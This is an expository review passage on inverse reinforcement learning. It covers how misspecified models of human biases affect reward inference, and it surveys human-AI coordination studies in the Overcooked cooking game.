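Other kinds of ambiguity in IRL are less serious. Doubling every reward changes no decision, and watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can resolve much of the remaining ambiguity. When the planner is unknown, adding environments doesn't necessarily help. Without any assumption about the planner, whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the maximum possible. If the robot has to fetch either a socket or a switch, it can limit its expected loss to half the maximum by tossing a coin.

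Scientists often use Occam's razor, choosing the simplest of the theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour has 1,000 bits. Any planner and reward function that explain this behaviour need at least about 1,000 bits too, since running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour. The explanation in which the person wants nothing needs hardly any more, because it consists of the stored behaviour and a reward of zero. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function also adds only a few bits to any explanation.

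An explanation that a sensible observer would accept must also record the person's biases. For example, seeing an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Such details make the sensible explanation longer, so a robot that prefers short explanations would pick an empty one. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their claims about the empty and sign-reversed explanations for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They argue only informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and call this a conjecture.

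People nevertheless judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, could settle the rest. Even the weak assumption that β is positive rules out a person who always chooses badly on purpose.

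Researchers can also watch people in tasks with known rewards, as they do when they calibrate β, although this assumes that participants want the points. Asking people to describe their values and biases is less reliable, since even the order of the questions can change their answers.

### Misreading a bias as noise

Since designers have to assume something about the planner, they need to know what a wrong assumption costs. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied this by altering the Bellman equation, which describes how a perfectly rational person values a situation s:

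V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The person considers each action a and the situations s′ it might lead to, with probabilities P. They add the immediate reward r to the value of what follows, discounted by γ, and take the action with the highest average. Changing one part of the equation gives one kind of bias:

| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
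| Maximum | Becomes a Boltzmann choice | Random mistakes |
| Probabilities P | Likely outcomes seem even likelier | Illusion of control |
| Probabilities P | Tilt toward good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| Reward r | Losses count more than gains | Loss aversion |
| Sum of present and future | Becomes a maximum | Caring only about the best moment |
| Discount γ, or number of steps | Shrinks | Short-sightedness |

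Chan and colleagues simulated people with each bias, since nobody can choose a real person's biases. Most simulations used small random environments with ten situations and 64 possible reward functions. They measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the robot finally assigned to the true reward function.

When the robot assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than its guess before watching them. In one grid example, a simulated person planned at most four steps ahead and went to the nearer of two rewards because the other was more than four steps away. A robot that assumed the person had considered both would infer that the nearer reward was worth almost as much as the other, or more.

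The robot could avoid this with an imperfect model. In many cases, it did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength than when it assumed noisy rationality. It also did better when it mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting, or the reverse.

These results seem to conflict with the later simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, in which fitting β removed most of the regret caused by short-sightedness and similar biases. Much of the difference is probably because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 in the misspecified model.

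The cart driver in the warehouse shows how much this can matter. The driver looks only two legs ahead, so they take the aisle although the yard is three minutes faster. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the driver cares only about time, which is true, or that they like the aisle enough to accept six extra minutes. After one trip through the aisle, it reaches these conclusions:

| Robot's model of the driver | Probability that the driver cares only about time |
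|---|---|
| Full foresight, β = 10 | Less than one in a trillion |
| Full foresight, β = 1 | 0.05 |
| Full foresight, fitted β (zero) | 0.50 |
| Two legs of foresight, β = 1 | 0.49 |

The fitted β is zero because the driver also takes the slower route on 95% of calibration trips, where only time counts. The robot therefore learns nothing from the trip. With the correct model it would still learn almost nothing, because a driver who looks two legs ahead would take the aisle in either case.

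The two studies also used different measures. Log loss heavily penalises a robot for being confidently wrong, while regret counts only the errors that change what the robot does.

### When a bias reveals more than rationality

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can reveal more about what they want than a perfectly rational one if the robot knows the bias. In one grid, a rational person always walks around a hole to reach a reward worth 4, whether a nearby reward is worth 1 or nothing. A short-sighted person goes to the nearby reward if it is worth anything, so the robot can tell from their path whether they value it.

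A simulated driver in a merging task had one of four possible reward functions and planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The robot knew how far ahead the driver planned:

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.44 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.25 |

With four equally likely candidate reward functions, a robot that learns nothing has a log loss of 1.386. Watching the most far-sighted driver therefore taught the robot almost nothing, because that driver merged between the same two cars under all four. The more short-sighted drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, which let the robot tell some of the reward functions apart.

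Random mistakes can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always takes the better of two routes, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. A noisily rational person takes it more often when it is better by 3, so a robot that knows β can estimate the difference by observing enough trips.

These benefits depend on favourable conditions. Chan and colleagues compared each bias with rationality at the strength that made the bias most informative. At many other strengths, the bias made inference worse, and in the random environments, loss aversion didn't help at any strength. The robot was also given the exact form and strength of the bias, which it wouldn't have for a real person. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task, but didn't test this.

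### Does a nearly correct model give nearly correct rewards?

In the worst case, a small error in the robot's model of the person can cause a large error in the reward it infers. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives an example in which a person picks a number a between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ). The best choice is a = θ, and the robot tries to infer θ by assuming the person is noisily rational.

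The person behaves exactly as the robot assumes unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, they are about a billion times more likely than the robot's model predicts to pick a number in one tiny region. If that region is just below 1, a robot that sees them pick a number in it will infer that θ is close to 1 when it is close to 0.

If this region is half a trillionth wide, the KL divergence between the person and the model is only about 0.006. But the person picks a number there about 3 times in 10,000, so the robot would rarely make the mistake.

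Hong and colleagues prove that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations, there is a person who is as close to the model as one likes, but whose inferred reward weights have a squared error more than half the largest possible. The theorem requires every observed action to be the person's most likely one. With continuous actions, the most likely action is the one with the highest probability density, and if the peak there is very narrow, the person may almost never choose an action within it. Hong and colleagues therefore consider such cases unlikely in practice.

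They also prove a more encouraging result:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL]

θ* is the true reward weights and θ̃ is the robot's estimate. The left side is the estimate's average squared error over the sets of observations the robot might receive. The right side contains the KL divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions for the true weights, averaged over the situations the person encounters. Halving this divergence therefore halves the upper limit on the average squared error.

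The bound requires strong log-concavity. This means that the log probability of an action, plotted against a reward weight, must bend downward everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. The curve then has at most one peak.

We can see why this helps by imagining a robot with plenty of data. Given the true weights, the wrong model fits the behaviour less well than the process that produced it, by an amount equal to the KL divergence. The robot's estimate fits at least as well as the true weights but no better than the real process, so the estimate and the true weights differ in fit by at most the KL divergence. Because of the curvature, weights that fit almost equally well must lie close together.

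The bound can still be loose. For a choice between two routes at β = 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking the better route. If the difference in reward can be as large as 3, the smallest curvature is 0.045 and 2/c is 44. With a KL divergence of 0.1, the bound would then allow an error of about 2.1 in a reward difference that is at most 3.

Log-concavity can also fail for ordinary behaviour. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares where going up from the centre is the best move if a reward weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. For a nearly optimal person, the probability of going up therefore peaks at both low and high weights, so a robot that sees the person go up can't tell whether the weight is low or high.

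In tests with simulated short-sightedness and false beliefs, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues then collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Reddy and colleagues used. The robot had to infer the position of the landing pad. Players often crashed before they moved far enough sideways, apparently because they didn't allow for gravity.

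The researchers trained one neural network to imitate all ten players and used it in place of a real person. The robot's model of this person mixed the network with a nearly perfect player. As the network's share increased, the error in the inferred position fell, and small errors in the model never produced very large errors in the inferred reward.

This is encouraging but limited evidence about people. The mixture ended as an exact copy of the "person", so the final error was almost certain to be small. A designer who adds missing biases to a planner one at a time might not see such steady progress. The test also involved only one unknown number, and the pooled network may not behave like any of the ten players.

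### Which wrong models do no harm?

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the measure of error that Hong and colleagues used, because a small error in the reward weights can reverse a decision while a much larger one may change nothing. They also object to the assumption that only one reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases.

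In an earlier paper, Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the model do no harm at all. One of their standards is that the inferred reward function must rank all policies in the same order as the true one. They prove that a reward function can differ from the truth in three ways and still meet this standard:

- **Scale.** The robot can multiply all rewards by the same positive number.
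- **Outcomes of one action.** It can move reward between the possible outcomes of an action if the action's average reward stays the same.
- **Potential shaping.** It can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the situation. This is like paying a bonus on entering a situation and taking it back on leaving.

With unlimited data, a wrong noisily rational model is then harmless only if the real person acts exactly as the model would for a reward function altered in these ways. A wrong but positive β meets this condition, which agrees with the simulations by Ghosal and colleagues in which a β that was too low barely raised regret.

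The noisily rational model tolerates more errors if the robot only needs to know the best policy. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) summarises the condition as people taking the best action more often than any other. The robot treats the most frequent action as the best one. It will therefore correctly infer the best action from a clumsy person who chooses it 40% of the time and spreads the rest over many different mistakes, but not from the cart driver, who makes the same mistake on 95% of trips.

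In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate also measure partial errors. They remove the harmless differences between two reward functions, then score the remaining difference from 0 to 1. They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

This seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, but part of the disagreement comes from the measure. Suppose two routes are worth 0.02 and 0 to a person with β = 1, who takes the better one 50.5% of the time. A slight habit missing from the model lowers this to 49.5%, and the robot infers that the other route is better by 0.02. Skalse and Abate's measure gives this error the maximum score of 1 because it reverses the order of the routes. But the squared error is tiny, and the person loses only 0.02 if the robot picks the wrong route. Designers should worry more about misspecification that reverses choices people care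 about.

### When the robot didn't see what the person saw

People can also look irrational because the robot's data leave out something they knew. In an example from *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026), doctors correctly prescribe treatment A when a patient's blood pressure is low, which happens 25% of the time, and treatment B when it is high. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that doctors make a mistake with a quarter of their patients. An assistant that acted on this inference would recommend B for everyone.

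Benac and colleagues estimate how much information could be missing. Their program first fits an ordinary reward function to the records and holds it fixed. For each patient, it then searches for the smallest adjustment to that function that would make the doctors' decisions look nearly optimal. Large adjustments suggest that the records may lack something important, although the method can't identify what it is. The tests used simulated navigation, simulated cancer treatment and records from real intensive care units, and none involved a robot.

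The method assumes that the doctors are experts who choose well. Someone who trusted the records over the doctors could attribute the same data to poor decisions. Similarly, when a person at the lamp table passes over the nearest socket, the robot has to decide whether the person was careless or noticed a crack that the camera missed.

### Taking an inferred reward to a new environment

Even a robot with the right model of how a person plans can infer a reward function that fails in other settings. If the sockets are always on the left, a reward for getting sockets and a reward for reaching left explain every reach equally well. When someone swaps the trays, the first predicts a reach to the right and the second a reach to the left. If the person wants sockets but the robot inferred a preference for reaching left, it will now fetch switches.

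The robot could settle the question by watching the person once or twice after the swap. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method for choosing which environments to watch a person in. The method first goes through all the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards, then picks the environment expected to reveal the most about what is still uncertain. For example, there would be no point in watching another hundred reaches with the sockets on the left.

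Villin and colleagues prove that, after the initial round, the loss in the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In a new environment, an additional error can remain if behaviour depends on something none of the available environments could reveal, and more demonstrations in those environments can't remove it.

They tested the method on simulated people in random environments with 20 situations and 5 actions. The robot saw 100 demonstrations from a set of ten environments, then had to act in 1,000 new ones. In some sets, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in others the differences were uneven. The table gives the worst loss in any new environment, multiplied by 100:

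| How the robot learned | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred rewards, choosing where to watch from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Inferred rewards, choosing after an initial round | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Inferred rewards, watching in each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inferred rewards from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copied behaviour from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

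When the environments differed from one another by similar amounts, observing behaviour in several of them helped far more than choosing them carefully. Robots that saw only one environment did worse when they inferred rewards than when they copied the behaviour they saw, so a reward function does not always transfer better than behaviour. However, the robot had to learn a separate reward for every combination of situation and action, so nothing it learned about one situation applied to another. Rewards based on shared features, such as the distance to an obstacle, might transfer better.

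In a second test, the robot could choose which of 100 mazes to watch a simulated person in, with three possible goals. A robot that chose the mazes from the first demonstration onward did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that was shown the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes in which the person couldn't reach any goal. The person wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that they had no preference among the other squares.

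A real person in such a maze might search for a way out or give up, and a robot that assumed noisy rationality could misread either response. The main results assume that people follow the noisily rational rule with a known level of noise. Villin and colleagues extend the theory to people who don't, but this adds an error that grows as their behaviour gets further from optimal.

### Learning the biases from data

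Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner instead of assuming it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, they trained a neural network to act as the planner. In one version, the network learned from simulated people whose reward functions were known. To infer a new person's reward function, the program then searched for the one that would make the network behave as that person did. In another version, the reward functions were unknown, so the network started close to noisy rationality and adapted to the observed behaviour.

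According to Chan and colleagues, learning biases was only slightly better than assuming noisy rationality. Shah and colleagues thought the benefit was small because the network was less reliable than exact planning. Hong and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues concluded that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge.

Schwarzer and colleagues avoid the planner by training a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. On Shah and colleagues' grid tasks, this method recovered almost all of the available reward. It matched or beat the version of the earlier method that also learned from known rewards, whichever bias the simulated people had.

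Schwarzer and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm with scripted demonstrators. Some demonstrators always reached for a position offset from the goal by a fixed rule. In the most extreme case, they reached for the goal's mirror image. The network could still infer the goal because it had been trained on enough examples with known rewards to learn the rule. Such extra data avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

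In another test, the demonstrators only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking it up. The arm then learned to move the object there. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer, it scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for an arm trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrators scored 0 or below.

The method needs a lot of data. In the main experiments, the network learned from 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their rewards. When the demonstrators circled around a wrong position, the network scored 0.78 at moving an object. With 80 tasks and 100 labelled situations each, the score fell to 0.02. Reaching a goal was easier, and the score fell from 0.93 to 0.50. If the labelled situations didn't cover everywhere the arm might go, the network sometimes rewarded the wrong behaviour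 there.

A context change could also undermine the method, because it assumes that people behave the same way during training and use. If the training data came from relaxed people and the robot then met hurried ones, the learned link between behaviour and rewards might no longer hold. The experiments used only simulated demonstrators, so they don't show how many examples the method would need from real people, or how well it would work with a new person's habits.

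### People who are still learning

A person's behaviour may also change because they are learning what they like or how to do a task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines mathematically what a robot can infer while the person is learning. If the person improves enough that their average loss per choice approaches zero, the robot can do almost as well by assuming that their most recent choice was the best one. But it can't necessarily infer how much they value the alternatives.

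For example, two people might try several kinds of film and settle on thrillers. One likes comedies almost as much and hates horror, while the other has the opposite tastes. If they stop trying other films soon enough, their choices may not reveal the difference. A robot that recommends thrillers will please both of them, but when no thrillers are available, it will have no basis for choosing between comedy and horror.

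The robot can learn more from someone whose choices stay noisily rational as their estimates of the rewards become accurate. It can count how often they choose each option and find the rewards that would produce those frequencies. Suppose a person with β = 1 chooses between two options at random 20 times before discovering that one has a reward higher by 1. On average, the robot will estimate a difference of about 0.78 after 100 choices and 0.98 after 1,000, because the 20 random choices make up a smaller share of the total.

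This result assumes that the robot knows β and that the person's estimates eventually become correct. A real person might settle into a habit before trying every option, and the robot would then mistake a lack of experience for a preference. The robot could check for this by watching what the person chooses when their usual option has run out.

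## Explicit models against learned predictors when the situation changes

A robot that only needs to predict a person can use a learned predictor instead of inferring a reward function, but the predictor may fail in situations unlike its training data. Swamy and colleagues compared the two approaches in a driving task and tested both again after changing the driver. The study used computer programs instead of people for all the human drivers.

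### The merging task

The study has two versions with different tasks. In the revised version, a robot car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane road, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. A simulated human driver follows in the middle or left lane. The robot can let the human pass and then pull in behind them, or move into the left lane ahead of them so that they have to make room. Moving in ahead earns the robot more reward because it loses less time, but the robot does this only if it predicts that the human will slow down.

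The simulated driver knew the robot's plan and chose the best response to it over the next five time steps. The explicit model used the same features and planning method as the driver, so it only had to learn the weights on those features. The learned predictor was a neural network that predicted the driver's plan for any plan the robot was considering. Swamy and colleagues trained it on three kinds of data. They also tested a robot with no model of the driver.

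| Learner | What it learned from |
|---|---|
| Explicit model | The driver's reactions to a robot car moving at constant speed nearby |
| Learned predictor, fixed data | The same reactions |
| Learned predictor, own data | The driver's reactions to the robot as it acted on the network's latest predictions |
| Learned predictor, idealised data | Its own data, plus reactions to a robot that planned with the driver's true decision rule |
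| No model of the driver | Trial and error with its own actions |

The explicit model and the networks also began with recordings of the driver alone on the road. Using only these recordings, the robot with the explicit model merged ahead of the driver, and more data improved its reward. The networks trained on fixed data or on their own data never learned to merge ahead. The network with idealised data eventually reached about the same reward as the explicit model, but needed roughly ten times as many samples. The robot without a model of the driver used several orders of magnitude more data and still did far worse.

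### Why the network stayed behind the other car

After training on recordings of solo driving, the two models made very similar predictions of where the driver would go, but they differed in how those predictions changed with the robot's plan. Suppose both models predict that the driver will hold 30 metres per second while the robot stays in its lane. If the robot considers pulling in ahead, the explicit model predicts that the driver will brake, because its reward function penalises getting close to another car. The network's training data included no examples of another car affecting the driver, so it predicts 30 metres per second whatever the robot does. A robot using the network therefore predicts a collision if it pulls in ahead, so it waits.

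Collecting more data didn't help because the robot kept waiting, so the new recordings only showed drivers passing it. Retraining on them confirmed the original prediction. To collect different data, the robot would have had to try merging ahead of the driver a few times without expecting it to work, which would risk a crash on a real road. The idealised data supplied these missing encounters. Swamy and colleagues suggest that recordings of people merging in front of each other might do the same.

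The explicit model's initial advantage also involved some luck. Data from solo driving doesn't show how much a driver minds being close to another car, but the fitting procedure happened to settle on a weight above zero for this preference. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the explicit model could also have got stuck if it had started from a different point and the data had come only from situations where the robot never affected the driver. Its advantage came from a designer who already knew that drivers avoid collisions and had put that into the reward function.

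### Winning with wrong predictions

Swamy and colleagues then altered the simulated driver so that the explicit model was wrong. One driver had blind spots, one planned a single step ahead instead of five, one could brake and steer only half as hard, and one aggressively tried to stay in front of the robot. The robots learned from each new driver. The explicit model did better with little data, and the network caught up in most cases but never overtook it.

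That is surprising, because a flexible predictor with plenty of suitable data should eventually beat a model with false assumptions. Swamy and colleagues traced the result to the robot's planner, which looked only a few steps ahead. Suppose the robot earns 1 point more per step by being ahead of the aggressive driver than by waiting, but loses 6 points for the close call while merging. Over five steps, merging is worth 5 − 6 = −1, so a robot with accurate predictions waits. A robot whose explicit model wrongly predicts that the driver will give way might expect to lose only 2 points, so merging seems to be worth 5 − 2 = 3. That robot merges, and after 20 steps it is 20 − 6 = 14 points better off than if it had waited.

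The explicit model's error thus compensated for the planner's short horizon. A planner that looked 20 steps ahead would also have merged when given the accurate predictions. The score also counts only the robot's own reward, so sparing the driver a close call does not raise it. A robot that cuts in because it wrongly expects an aggressive driver to brake is a poor example of robustness, even if it arrives sooner.

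### The first version reached a different conclusion

In the first version of the study, from January 2019, the robot started behind the human's car and had a strong incentive to get past. The best plan was to nudge the human aside while barely leaving the lane. Swamy and colleagues concluded at the time that learned predictors performed better once they had enough interaction data.

| | First version | Revised version |
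|---|---|---|
| Robot's task | Get past a car ahead | Merge in front of a car behind |
| Network trained on its own data | Almost matched the explicit model, with about 100 times the data | Never learned to merge ahead |
| When the explicit model was wrong | Network overtook it for three of seven altered drivers | Network caught up in most cases but didn't overtake |

With the driver who planned only one step ahead, the explicit model in the first version stopped improving after about 250 samples. The network overtook it at about 500, having learned that it could make this driver move aside without a full lane change. With a driver whose sense of personal space had a different shape, the network needed about 900 samples to overtake the explicit model. The explicit model did worst with the simulated nervous beginner.

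The network probably learned from its own data in the first task because a robot pushing forward from behind can hardly avoid provoking a reaction. In the revised task, the robot could avoid provoking one by waiting. Swamy and colleagues changed the task because they realised that most wrong predictions in the first version still led to the right plan, since the driver would usually move out of the way. Neither version gives a general ranking of the approaches, because which one works better depends on whether the robot's ordinary behaviour produces informative reactions and on how much its plan depends on the predictions.

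In the transfer test in both versions, the robots learned from the original driver and were then tested with the altered ones without retraining. The explicit model did better with every altered driver in the first version and with most of them in the second. In the revised task, several alterations made the driver slower, so merging ahead became easier. The explicit model kept predicting that the driver would let the robot in, and that prediction now worked even better. The network received unfamiliar inputs and predicted poorly. The explicit model also did better with the aggressive driver, so the slower drivers don't account for all of its advantage. But these tests changed only the driver, not the road, the robot's goal or the options, and nobody knows whether real drivers depart from the model in similar ways.

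### Cooking with real people

The best evidence with people comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used five kitchens, including a cramped one where the cooks collide and one where neither cook can make soup alone. Each person's partner is a program on a screen, so these results don't involve a physical robot.

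Many game-playing programs learn through self-play, practising against or alongside copies of themselves. Such an agent comes to expect its partner to play as well as it does and in the same way. This expectation is fairly safe in a competitive game, because an opponent's mistake can only help a player who has planned for the worst. It is risky in a shared task. In one example, an agent aims for an outcome worth 8 points that requires its partner to choose well. The partner chooses badly, and both get 1 point, the worst possible result.

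Carroll and colleagues compared an agent that practised with a model of people, called a behaviour clone, with agents that practised through self-play or within a population of other programs. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, then used half of the recordings to train the clone and the other half to train a separate network that stood in for a person during testing. The self-play agents scored very well with each other and far worse with the stand-in. The agent that had practised with the clone did much better with the stand-in than the self-play agents did.

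Sixty people then played online, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the clone scored significantly higher than the self-play agents (p = 0.01) and the population agents (p < 0.01). It led in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best alternative in the other two. The test has 224 degrees of freedom from only 60 people, which suggests it treated each person's games as independent, so the p-values are probably too small.

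The advantage was smaller than in the simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned to work around an inflexible partner, which the stand-in couldn't do. In the cramped kitchen, for instance, self-play agents kept taking one path to the serving hatch even when a person was blocking it, and people could learn to keep out of the way.

### When a poor prediction helps and a good one hurts

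The clone learned from people playing with other people, but the agent used it to prepare for games in which a person's partner would be a program. The clone predicted real players much less accurately than it predicted the stand-in, yet it still made the agent a better partner. A rough imitation of human play was enough because the agent only needed to learn habits that suit human partners, such as using both pots or giving way in a corridor.

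Carroll and colleagues also gave the clone to a planner, which computed a near-optimal sequence of actions by treating the clone's predictions as exact. The planner did well when it had a perfect model of the stand-in. With the clone, which had learned from different games in the same kitchens, it got stuck in loops and could do much worse. For example, if the clone wrongly predicts that the partner will step aside, the planner may keep waiting. The clone had helped an agent that learned from practice, but it harmed the planner, which relied on each prediction. The planner results come only from tests with the stand-in, in two kitchens.

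### A model that expects people to repeat their mistakes

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, used the noisily rational model to predict recorded games between people and found it no more accurate than random guessing in any of the three kitchens they tested. They attributed this to the model's assumption that each mistake is independent of the last. If a person takes a slower route to work four days running, the model predicts the faster route on the fifth day with the same confidence as on the first.

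Their alternative keeps the exponential formula but applies it to whole policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. A person chooses a policy once, with better policies more likely, and then sticks to it. Watching them reveals which policy they chose.

As a simplified example, suppose 75% of commuters usually take the faster route, 25% usually take the slower one, and everyone takes their usual route on 90% of days. Then 30% of all trips use the slower route, and a model that ignores each person's consistency always predicts a 30% chance that a commuter will take it. A model that updates its estimate of a person's usual route predicts 70% after they take the slower route once, and 90% after they take it four days in a row.

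Real policies cover far too many situations to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes a situation and a string of random numbers as input. Each string produces a different style of play. They rewarded the network for producing styles that score well and differ from one another. They then trained another network on thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action from the previous ones. Neither network required data from people, because the game's rules define what earns points.

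The resulting model predicted the recorded players nearly as well as a behaviour clone trained on other people's games, although it had less than three minutes of each player's behaviour to adapt to. In several kitchens, it learned to predict a particular player's recurring mistake, while the noisily rational model kept predicting the better action. This is strong evidence that people's errors in the game are consistent, and that an explicit model can use this consistency to predict what they do.

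The comparison tested the clone only in kitchens covered by its training data. The hybrid should have its greatest advantage in a new kitchen, where the clone would have no human data but the hybrid's designers could recompute its predictions from the layout and the scoring rules. Laidlaw and Dragan also tested cooperation only with a simulated partner. Agents that had practised with the hybrid did better than those that had practised with noisily rational partners, and almost as well as those that had practised with a clone. The simulated partner was also a behaviour clone, which may have favoured the last group.

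The hybrid also relies on people wanting what the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with onions nearby and tomatoes far away. Onion soup is more efficient, so programs that maximise points will make only onion soup. If a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, an agent trained with those programs spoils it. A model that expects consistent mistakes could learn that this person keeps fetching tomatoes, but it would at first treat tomato soup as an unlikely error.

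### Unfamiliar situations or incompatible habits?

Carroll and colleagues raised another explanation for their result. A behaviour clone acts more randomly than a self-play agent, so an agent that trains with a clone encounters more varied situations. This could make the agent a better partner even if the clone models people badly. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planner, which can compute a plan in any situation, still did badly when it assumed an optimal partner.

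Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, found more support for it, using only programs as partners. They trained ten agents separately by self-play, in which each agent practises only with itself, and then paired them with each other. They compared these agents with ten other self-play agents that started each practice game from situations that had come up when different agents played together.

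| Kitchen | Score with an unfamiliar partner, ordinary training | Score with varied starting situations | Points lost by switching to an unfamiliar partner, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 → 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 → 44 |
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 → 71 |

Many failures came from unfamiliar situations. When a plate was on an unexpected counter, for example, an agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up and putting down the same onion. This is covariate shift, and a better theory of what the partner wants wouldn't fix it. In the other two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well with unfamiliar partners.

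Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of situations explains most of the difficulty. That fits Forced Coordination better than Coordination Ring, where 60% of the loss remained. In Coordination Ring, the cooks move around a loop, and agents that prefer opposite directions collide however many situations they have practised. (The agents also got better at playing with themselves there, which makes the remaining loss look larger.)

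People may bring such incompatible habits to the game too. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with agents trained to handle several conventions (stable ways of dividing the work). Of 5,000 situations that one agent encountered with people in Coordination Ring, 2,349 clearly matched a convention it had practiced with, and only about half of those matched the same one.

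### Practising with many partners, or in many kitchens

If the main problem is unfamiliar situations and habits, designers may not need a model of people. They can instead train an agent with a wide range of simulated partners and hope that real people's behaviour falls within that range.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, vary practice partners by penalising them for entering chosen situations. A partner that loses points near one corner of the kitchen, for example, has to find another way to deliver soup. The final agent, which is not penalised, practises with these partners and with copies of itself. Paired with unfamiliar programs in Counter Circuit, it scored 168, compared with 107 for the best of six earlier methods. When trained without the penalised partners, it scored 38.

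Forty people then played 60-second games with agents from the different methods, without knowing which was which. Kang and colleagues' agents scored highest in all five kitchens. They also had the fewest collisions with people per delivery and received the highest ratings for smooth cooperation. The agents had practised in the same kitchens, so only the human partners were new to them. The researchers tuned their own method's settings for each environment but ran the earlier methods from published code, which could account for some of the lead.

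Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, search for partners that expose an agent's weaknesses. They look for the largest gap between a partner's score with a copy of itself and its score with the agent. A partner that scores 200 with a copy and 80 with the agent has a gap of 120. This measure avoids selecting saboteurs, as choosing the partner with whom the agent scores worst would do, because a saboteur that scores nothing with anyone has a gap of zero. The partners come from a generative model, a network that produces new styles of play similar to those in its training data. The method builds on *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), which also explored adding small amounts of human data to such a model. In live games with people, Chaudhary and colleagues' agent did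 better than five earlier methods.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchen as well as the partner. They trained a group of self-play agents in thousands of computer-generated kitchens, with the onions, pots and serving hatch in different places. They saved early, middle and late versions of each agent to represent different levels of skill. The final agent practised with all of these versions across the generated kitchens. It also learned to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner is about to do.

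Seventy-three people recruited online each played one game with each of six methods, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. Zhang and colleagues' agent had the highest average score in both kitchens. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others, and said it got in their way less. It had not trained in either kitchen, whereas four of the other five had trained in the one where people played with them. This is the clearest evidence with people that an agent can work with a new partner in a new layout.

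The new kitchens still had the same ingredients, controls and goal as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods in 100 more unseen kitchens. Their own method did best there and the four methods trained in single kitchens failed, but all the players in these tests were programs.

The studies by Kang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues show that some kinds of variety are better than others. Neither study compared its agents with one trained with a clone of human players, so the studies don't show that variety can replace data from people.

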